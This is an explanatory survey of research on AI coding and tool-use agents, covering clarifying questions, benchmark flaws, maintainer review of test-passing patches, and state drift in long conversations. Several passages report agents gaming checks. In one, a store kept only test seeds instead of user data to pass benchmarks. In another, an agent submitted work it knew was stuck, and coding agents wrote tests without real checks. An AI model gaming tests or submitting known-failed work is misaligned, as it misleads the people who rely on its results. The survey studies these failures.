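Pu and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied what agents do about gaps in instructions by making 285 incomplete variants of 188 complete tasks from three benchmarks. The tasks cover general tool use, office work in a simulated company and software repair. A language model split each instruction into pieces that concerned the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. It estimated how much the task depended on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it, then deleted one or two pieces.

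A deleted sentence may turn out not to matter, so trial runs sort the variants:

- In 121 outcome-critical variants, every trial failed without the missing information.
- In 94 divergent variants, at least one trial succeeded but the trials ended in different states.
- In 70 benign variants, agents reliably worked out what was missing.

Pu and colleagues also discarded variants that had become different but complete tasks. For example, removing the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "find all users", which is still a clear request. Sorting variants by results avoids disputes about whether a sentence sounds vague, but the labels depend on the agents in the trials. A stronger agent might infer a missing detail that these agents couldn't, which would change a variant's label from outcome-critical to benign.

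Pu and colleagues then gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The user answered only questions about the deleted pieces, and a task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 100% with complete instructions, 47% with incomplete ones and 78% when it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts, and its pass rate rose from 42% to 74%. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with complete instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts, and its pass rate stayed at 79%, compared with 96% with complete instructions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking helped much less on the office work, where no model gained more than about 7 percentage points.

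Another language model then looked for faults in how the agents asked questions. The table shows the percentage of attempts with each fault, counting only attempts in which the agent asked at least one question.

| Model | Poorly formed question | Excessive asking | Too little asking | Misread reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 38 | 21 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 22 | 25 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63 | 15 | 25 | 13 |
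| Gemini 3 Pro | 52 | 12 | 27 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 8 | 31 | 8 |

The first column looks worse than it is, because the most common fault was packing several questions into one, which can be confusing but may also save an interruption. Misreading a reply is more serious, because the user has spent time answering and the agent still does the wrong thing.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether a short note in the prompt would change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. When the note said the user was waiting to answer and told the model not to guess, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and reached about 65% of the tasks' intermediate goals. When the note said the user was very busy and told the model to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and reached 56% of the goals. The model also asked less on benign variants than on outcome-critical ones,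 so it could partly distinguish which gaps mattered.

### Do agents notice the gap?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tests separately whether agents notice missing information and whether they use the answers to their questions. It uses 500 software problems whose descriptions GPT-4o shortened, removing details such as error messages. Agents worked with the full description, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who had the full text. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with full descriptions, compared with 54% for the much weaker Llama 3.1 70B.

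Agents did worse when they had to decide whether to ask. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the shortened descriptions. When the prompt called questions critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions for only 3% of the full descriptions. The same prompt made Llama ask questions for 93% of the full descriptions, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would have been counted as failing to notice the missing information.

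*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on gaps they usually can't see until they start work. Its 300 tasks, half software repair and half database queries, contain 1,131 "blockers", usually three to five per task. Some are missing values, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick" pit stops. Others are ambiguous phrases or contradictory instructions. The agent has to ask about them because the answers aren't in the files and are too hard to guess. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers with normal access but only 11% when it could read just the task description.

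Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with Ask-F1. Precision, *P*, is the share of questions that concern a real blocker, and recall, *R*, is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve. Ask-F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either *P* or *R* is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

The table shows the results from April 2026 as percentages. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

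| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

These drops are so large partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so it can ask about most of them and still fail most of the tasks. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on databases.

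The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and confidently worked from wrong assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often. In 45% of the failures that a language model classified as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway, so better detection alone wouldn't fix those cases.

Training can help agents ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers found. The model then asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than which details are typically missing in one field.

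More recent models do much better on this benchmark. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 66.9 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. In April, no model scored above 58% on Ask-F1 or passed more than 40% of the tasks in either field when it had to ask, so all three scores are an improvement by either measure.

A harness can also help by separating the search for possible questions from the choice of which to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) collects a broad set of questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. On small programming tasks with a limit of five questions, it balanced precision and recall better than three other methods did. This held for each of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. Two of the other methods let the model decide what to ask, and it often missed necessary questions.

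### Ask early or look first?

An answer can come too late to help an agent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 of the LHAW variants by supplying the missing information at fixed points in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. On tool-use tasks where the goal was missing, the pass rate was 40% without the information and 80% with complete instructions. It was 78% when the information came a tenth of the way through the run, but only 50% when it came 30% of the way through. From 70% onwards, the information no longer helped.

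Agents could wait longer to ask about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, than about missing goals. Their pass rate was 33% without the missing input, 46% when they received it a tenth of the way through, and 36% when they received it halfway through. An agent that knows the goal can do useful work before it knows where every file is, but one with the wrong goal may have to discard all its work. Some of these averages come from only a few tasks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between goals and inputs.

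Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask questions in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude at the halfway point, which is far too late to ask about a missing goal.

This seems to conflict with the HiL-Bench result, where agents found few gaps until they had explored. But an agent can often tell from the instruction alone that the goal is unclear, and it should clarify the goal before it builds anything. Questions about details can wait until it has looked briefly at the project. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some it could have answered from the code, and obtained only slightly more information than Claude Sonnet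 4.

### What the user cannot tell the agent

Asking works only if the user can give a useful answer. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (October 2026), Chen, Zhong and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, question a simulated user to turn one-line software ideas into detailed requirements. When the user gave precise answers, 45% of the questions clarified at least one requirement, compared with 18% when the user was vague and 21% when the user kept changing their mind. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped after two or three rounds with the precise user but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague one, even though most answers added nothing.

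GPT-5.6-Sol also had the lowest share of useful questions overall, yet it wrote the most accurate requirements. It probably filled many gaps with sensible guesses. A correct guess gains a point, a contradictory one loses a point and an omitted requirement earns nothing, so guessing improves the expected score whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. In real work, the harm from one wrong guess can far outweigh the benefit of a correct one.

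Agents sometimes ask for information that the user never had. In Ambig-SWE, DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know. The problem is greater when the user doesn't know that a requirement exists, as with the owners in Liu and colleagues' tasks, where the agent has to find the requirement in the project. HiL-Bench tests the opposite case, in which only the user has the answer. In real use, an agent doesn't know in advance whether the user has the answer.

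There is less evidence on whether agents can judge when to look for hidden context. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated town, where someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. The agent first estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need, and this estimate limits it to between zero and five look-ups. On 100 such questions, this raised the score for covering the unstated need by 0.07 compared with an agent that skipped the estimate. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as both the agent and the judge, so the results may not apply to current agents. The estimates also predicted poorly how much a look-up would help, and the gain came from the limit on look-ups.

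Looking first can also help an agent ask questions the user can answer. If the agent had asked the owner of the online shop with the failing checkout for "any other requirements", the owner couldn't have told it about double charges. But if it reports that most timed-out payments went through and asks whether to complete those orders without charging the customers again, the owner can answer in a few seconds.

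## Why can work that passes its tests still be rejected?

Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and most projects require more. METR had software maintainers review AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's tests, and the maintainers rejected about half of it, even after adjusting for how strictly they judged human work. The code came from 2024 and 2025 models, but newer models also score much lower when a benchmark grades more than whether the code works. Some tests also fail correct work because they enforce details that no agent could have inferred.

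### What the hidden tests check

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from problems that open-source developers have already fixed. Each fix was submitted as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers either merge into the main version of the code or send back. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent gets the original problem report and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests that its patch (a set of changes to the code) has to pass.

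Such tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can't reveal a fault that appears only with other inputs. They also don't check whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or leaves unrelated files alone, all of which matter to the people who later change the code.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a patch that works but that a maintainer would still refuse. The task is to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning the program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the error stream, where the function also prints. The output is the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning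 will go there. The task's criteria require proper use of the function for merging, so the patch fails.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR measured how much difference a human reviewer makes. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models: three versions of Claude Sonnet, plus Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, because a real pull request often needs tests of its own.

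Maintainers sometimes disagree about good work too, so METR included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

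On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points below without the adjustment. METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness about final details doesn't explain the difference.

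Some rejections concerned code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's standards. Many of these standards are implicit requirements, since an agent can often infer them from the surrounding code. Other patches broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a meaningful share of the rejections were for basic functional errors. Unstated requirements therefore account for fewer of the rejections than the headline result might suggest.

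The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

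METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests but only 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are unreliable because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length, but METR considers the large difference between the two figures robust.

It's unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, this could be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a larger standard error. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

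METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after maintainers comment on it. METR also thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The study does show that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can solve 60% of a project's real problems without further help.

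### Do newer models write code that maintainers would accept?

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and models have since come close to the maximum score on the benchmark. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports that Claude Opus 5 passes at least 90% of the tasks at every difficulty level. The nearest equivalent of METR's study for newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues built at Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

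Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write FrontierCode's 150 tasks and decided which conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that violates any of these conditions scores 0. Patches that meet them all earn points for further qualities, such as readability. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% across all tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

These scores aren't acceptance rates, because a mergeable patch can score less than 100%. They reflect stated requirements as well as implicit ones, since the prompt includes the project's written rules on testing and style. Language models judge code quality using the maintainers' criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the June scores may not be comparable with the current ones.

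Senior SWE-Bench offers a rough comparison over time. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 produced working solutions in 62.1% of its attempts, but only 34.7% of attempts also met the standards for code quality and project practice. This means that about 56% of its working solutions met the standards. For its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, that share rose to about 64%, although the model did not produce working solutions more often. Part of this change may be due to chance or to changes in the benchmark, and the judges are language models here too.

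In July, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each met the stricter standard on 33 tasks. Only 13 of these tasks were the same for all three, and at least one model met the standard on 55. So when one model failed a task, another model from the same period could often meet the standard.

### Requirements that nobody could infer

A failed test doesn't always mean the work is wrong. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved reliably, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the agent has to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the developer of the original fix happened to create, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another task, the tests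 cover three separate problems that the original fix dealt with, but the description mentions only one.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation later that year after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated these tasks in the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. A separate review by five experienced engineers per task found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

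The audit found four main faults:

- Some tests enforce details of implementation that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Some prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Some prompts are misleading or contradict the tests.
- Some tests check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass.

These faults can make scores too low or too high. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%, so the best models must also pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and memory may explain others. On a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests require a parameter that the description doesn't mention, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

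Flawed tests could also affect METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. If the tests had failed many good patches, the true acceptance rate would be higher and the 24-point difference smaller. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 problems, and they found a wrongly failed patch for only one problem. The sample was small and not random, but correcting for the error rate in it hardly changed the results.

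OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code because nearby code and conventions can often resolve an ambiguity in the prompt. By the same reasoning, an implicit requirement is fair only if something available to the agent gives it a reason to choose that requirement over the alternatives. The agent has no such reason to choose the function name "get_annotation", so it can't guess that requirement. The rule about long warnings is probably fair because the task was to handle every warning through a single function, though some developers might call it a matter of taste.

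*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a fair unstated requirement. The team asked an agent to build a database with a memory budget of 8 GB. The first viable version used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the start of testing. The instructions didn't say to leave memory for incoming requests, but the agent could have inferred this because a database has to handle requests. After the team added a field for spare memory to the specification, the same agent left about 15% of the budget free.

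### The database that stopped storing data

The same team found a less obvious failure in a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns it on request. Their system, Jitskit, uses agents to design, write and test such a store over many rounds to make it faster. After about 12 rounds without progress, the store's operations per second rose roughly sixfold, and it still passed its correctness tests.

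A human reviewer was surprised by the gain and read the code. The benchmark generated each test value from its key and a small starting number, called a seed, and the agent had noticed the pattern. Its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key, not the value, and recalculated the value whenever a test requested it.

This made the store faster because all the data it needed now fitted in memory. The paper's sample specification has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB in total, and a memory budget of 8 GB. The same number of 16-byte seeds takes up 4 GB. But real users' data doesn't follow the benchmark's formula, so the store couldn't have returned what they had saved.

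*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains this failure with two gaps. One, the requirement gap, is the difference between what the people responsible for the software want and what they have written down. In the online shop example, it was the difference between the true requirements, *R*, and the stated ones, *S*. In the key-value store example, nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply.

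The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. "Model" here means a description of the environment the software will run in, not a language model. The tests were written for predictable values, but real values can be anything.

The missing requirement and the predictable test values each needed their own fix. If the team had written down that the store must keep all values but had still tested it with predictable ones, the trick would have passed. Unpredictable test values would have exposed the trick, but an agent might still have violated the unwritten requirement in some other way. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues recommend test values that the agent can't reconstruct, along with checks such as restarting the store to see whether the data survives.

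Another of their examples involves only a model gap. In one set of test data, the keys were closely packed whole numbers, so the agent used each key as a position in a list. This was fast and gave correct results for that data. With text as keys, or with new keys added later, different entries could have been assigned the same position, and the store would have returned wrong values without warning. The requirement to return the right value was clear, but the test data didn't represent real use.

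Krentsel and colleagues distinguish the requirement gap and the model gap from an evaluation gap, in which the work violates a written requirement under the assumed conditions but the tests don't detect it. METR's maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests without solving the reported problem, and these appear to be examples of the evaluation gap. Better tests narrow this gap, and a formal proof can close it. But a proof only establishes that the software meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions, so the other two gaps remain.

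The evaluation gap can be wide when agents write their own tests. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) studied 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak explicit checks or none. A test with no explicit check runs the code without comparing the result with the right answer, so it may pass as long as nothing crashes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes hiding the final tests from the agent that builds the software. This prevents the agent from fitting its work to the tests, but addressing the requirement and model gaps still requires human approval and evidence from real use.

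A team can specify a task completely if it is narrow enough. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two small numbers, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and one formula gives the right output for each. Most software is harder to specify, partly because people discover what they want by seeing the results. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who realises only after an agent has processed a large refund that such refunds need human approval.

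Some faults therefore appear only after a project has accepted the work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human ones. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agents' changes would. Of the fixes to agents' work, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the original change. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest, so even a careful reviewer would have had little warning.

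## Can agents keep an accurate picture of a task that changes?

Agents often lose track of a changing task, even when the whole conversation is only a few pages long. In tests from 2026, small and mid-sized models frequently used a number or decision that a later message had replaced. They did better when the prompt or harness made them write down which numbers and decisions were current. The main experiments did not include the strongest models, so there is much less evidence about them.

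### Comparing what the code should do with what it does

In August 2025, Conrad Irwin described the problem from an engineer's point of view in *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software*, an essay for Zed, which makes a code editor. Irwin had interviewed many software engineers and noticed that the effective ones repeat four steps. They form a picture of the requirements, write code to meet them, form a picture of what the code actually does, and correct the code or the requirements where the two pictures differ.

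Irwin accepts that language models write code well and can usually fix a problem once someone identifies it. But he argues that they can't keep both pictures clear enough to compare them. They assume their code works. When a test fails, they guess whether to change the code or the test, and sometimes they delete everything and start again.

The clinic's booking system shows why an agent needs both pictures to interpret a failed test. Suppose the agent has renamed the database table "appointments" to "bookings", and a test then fails with the message that there is no table called "appointments". If the message comes from the agent's new reminder script, the script is wrong. If it comes from a test written before the renaming, the test is out of date and the code may be fine. The message is the same in both cases, so the agent can choose the right repair only if it knows that the new name is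 intentional and which files still use the old one.

The essay reports no experiments, and Irwin limits his claim to the models of the time and to work above a certain complexity. The essay's title is now an overstatement. Agents finish software tasks that take a person about a week, which they could hardly do without some working model. A later Zed post, *On Programming with Agents*, describes agents as part of the team's daily work. But researchers have since tested Irwin's narrower claim, that models lose track of what is currently true.

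The idea that programming depends on such a picture is much older than language models. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it for the knowledge that lets a person do something intelligently, explain it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, why it is written the way it is, and how a requested change would fit into the design.

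Naur's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A second team took over the compiler to extend it, with the code, full documentation and advice from the original developers. Even so, in several proposals the team ignored features that the design already offered and added patches that would have spoiled its simplicity. The original developers spotted this immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Naur concluded that documents can't fully convey a theory and that newcomers have to acquire it by working alongside people who have it.

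An agent that starts with only a project's files is in a similar position to the second team. But Naur was writing about people, and an agent can reread an entire project far more often than a person would, so his argument doesn't show how much of the theory an agent can reconstruct.

### Memory, context and general knowledge

A good memory doesn't guarantee a good working model. An agent's memory system stores text from earlier work and retrieves it when it seems relevant. At the clinic, a search might return one note that calls the table "appointments" and another that calls it "bookings". Both notes were accurate when the agent wrote them, but the agent still has to work out which name applies now.

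A longer context window doesn't solve this either, because outdated facts stay in it alongside current ones. Nielsen writes in *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It’ll Fix Everything* that people revise and simplify their picture of a problem until they see the solution, while users of language models keep adding text to the context and hope it will eventually be enough.

A model gets general knowledge from its training, such as how time zones work and what a calendar library usually does, but it can't learn from training that someone renamed this clinic's table this afternoon.

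Condensing or reorganising an agent's history doesn't always help it. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, compared several ways of doing this on LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks in which an agent has to bring about a specified result. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded on 43.6% of the tasks when its context contained the complete record of its earlier steps. A method that compresses the record raised this to 49.9%, but one that organises it by subgoal lowered it to 24.6%, and one that keeps only what seems relevant to the next action lowered it to 17.3%. Luo and colleagues suspect that shortening the record often removes information the agent needs.

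### How a fact goes out of date

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "state drift" for errors like the clinic agent's use of the old table name. Better retrieval can't prevent such an error, because the current fact is already in the context.

In one of their examples, a shopper tells an assistant to order 10 snack packs a week. Several conversations later, the shopper works out that two weeks will need 20 packs, and the assistant confirms it. Later still, the shopper reduces the weekly order to 7, and finally asks how many packs to buy for a two-week school trip. The answer is 14, but an assistant that looks for a two-week total will find 20, which nobody withdrew. To get 14, it has to recognise that the 20 came from 10 × 2 and that the 10 no longer applies.

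Fan and colleagues call this a sequence error and distinguish it from four other types of scenario:

- In a status error, the agent sticks to an earlier decision after the situation has changed. One user has a rule that puts a quarterly bonus above $6,200 into a retirement account and leaves one below $1,900 in a checking account. A bonus of $7,017 goes into the retirement account. The next is only $1,517, and the user asks whether to do the same as last time. By the user's own rule, the money should stay in the checking account.
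- In a salience error, a value that people mention often crowds out the one that counts. A research team decides that the method with the best score will head its main table. Its members keep referring to a method that scores 0.448, while one of them mentions just once that another method has risen from 0.338 to 0.695. The agent names the familiar method.
- Compound errors combine several of these mechanisms.
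- Anti-trap scenarios test for the opposite mistake. The earlier value still holds, and an agent fails if it discards that value too readily, for example because a later message mentions a different number in passing.

The anti-trap scenarios are necessary because an agent could otherwise do well by always using the latest number it finds.

### How many failures are due to drift?

Fan and colleagues first looked for drift in LongMemEval, an existing set of questions about long conversation histories. They used a version whose prompts include every fact needed for the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mid-sized Chinese model, failed 36 of 306 questions. Fan and colleagues attributed 16 of these failures to drift, which is 44% of the failures but only about 5% of all the questions. In 10 others, the model answered when it should have recognised that the conversation didn't contain the answer. In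 9 it gave the right answer in the wrong form, and in one it used the current facts but reasoned badly.

In one case of drift, a user mentions a 5-gallon aquarium, talks at length about a new 20-gallon one, and mentions in half a sentence a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. When the user later asks how many tanks there are, including the child's, the model answers two instead of three. The model left out a fact it had seen, though no fact in the conversation was outdated, so "drift" covers incomplete pictures as well as old ones. Drift explained 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combine facts from several conversations, but only 2 of the 8 on questions about a fact that had changed.

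The figure of 16 depends heavily on how the judges classified the failures. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o, classified them separately, and Fan and colleagues counted a failure as drift only if both labelled it that way. DeepSeek-V4 labelled 23 of the 36 failures as drift and GPT-4o labelled 20. Two judges who picked that many at random would overlap on about 13, so an overlap of 16 is weak confirmation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.37. DeepSeek-V4 scored 0.67 against itself when it classified the failures twice, which shows only that it was fairly consistent. Two people also labelled a sample of 12 failures, half of which the judges had disagreed on. One person found one case of drift and the other found three, compared with six for the model judge.

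Drift seems to be much more common in some tasks than in others. On MemoryArena, another existing benchmark, a model judge attributed 63.5% of failures in shopping tasks to drift, but only 19% in travel planning, where agents more often misunderstood what they had to provide. These percentages are probably too high, given how the judge's labels compared with human ones.

Fan and colleagues also argue that drift isn't simply a lack of reasoning. On 50 questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 84% correctly without step-by-step reasoning and 76% with it. Reasoning corrected three answers but introduced seven new errors. That difference could easily be chance, and the test is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. By contrast, on *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, turning reasoning on raised the scores of all five model families that offer the choice, by 7 to 14 percentage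 points. This affects how far readers can rely on Fan and colleagues' other results, because they turned reasoning off in their main experiments.

### What StateMemBench measures

It is hard to tell from an ordinary failure why an agent used the wrong fact, so Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a benchmark in which they control the cause. Each scenario starts as a short program that sets values, changes them and applies rules. Running the program gives the correct answer. They also run simple faulty strategies, such as "use the value that people mention most often", and keep the scenario if at least one of these gives a wrong answer, which becomes the trap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then turns the program into natural conversation about research, shopping or personal finance.

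The benchmark has 234 scenarios. Of these, 190 are short, with about 165 messages and one question each. The other 44 each have about 600 messages, three traps and a three-part question, which makes 322 questions in total, counting each part separately. The conversations make explicit which facts depend on which, so a model doesn't have to infer, for example, that the number of packs for a trip depends on the weekly order.

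The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Two models read the complete conversation. The last column shows one of them using StateMem, a memory system that Fan and colleagues designed.

| Type of scenario | Questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full conversation | GPT-5.4-Nano, full conversation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with StateMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 116 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 30.2 |
| Salience | 51 | 5.9 | 56.9 | 21.6 |
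| Sequence | 72 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Compound | 44 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 27.3 |
| Anti-trap | 39 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 87.2 |
| All | 322 | 14.9 | 27.7 | 36.3 |

With the full conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the trap answer, the specific mistake that the scenario invited, to 64% of the questions. These answers made up about three quarters of its errors. The short conversations contain about 3,000 tokens and the long ones at most 15,000, a small fraction of what current models can read, so a lack of space in the context window can't explain the result.

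The low scores are weak evidence of how often drift occurs in practice, because Fan and colleagues kept a scenario only if Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, usually fell for the trap when it read the full conversation. They also required that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually answer correctly when it read only the relevant parts. This shows that the questions are answerable, but not how well a stronger model would do with the full text.

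The main comparison included only small and mid-sized models, and each result comes from a single run. GPT-5.4-Nano is the smallest version of its generation, yet it answered 57% of the salience questions correctly, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because small models differ this much, the results are a poor basis for predicting how GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models would do.

### Recording what replaced what

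StateMem tries to prevent drift by keeping a list of what currently holds. With the snack packs, it would work as follows:

1. After each message, a language model extracts any statements that may matter later and notes where each came from and what it depends on. It records "10 packs a week" and "20 packs for two weeks", with a link from the total to the weekly number.
2. When the shopper switches to 7 packs, the language model marks the old weekly number as replaced and adds the new one. An ordinary program follows the link and flags the total of 20 as possibly outdated.
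3. When the shopper asks for the total, the answering model sees only the statements that still stand, with the flag next to the 20. Its instructions tell it to recalculate flagged values from the current numbers, which gives 7 × 2 = 14.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of the benchmark's questions correctly and gave the trap answer to 49%. The best rival method, which searches the conversation for passages similar in meaning to the question, answered 20.5% correctly. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem scored 23.3%, about the same as GraphRAG (22.4%), which turns the conversation into a network of linked facts.

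Fan and colleagues also tested which parts of StateMem matter. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extracting statements alone scored 17.4%, and marking replaced statements raised this to 29.8%. The full system scored 36.3%. This fell to 30.1% without the instruction to recalculate, but rose slightly to 37.3% without the flags derived from the links. In the long conversations, those flags led the model to abandon answers that were still right. The benefit therefore came mainly from recording which statements replaced which and from telling the model to recalculate.

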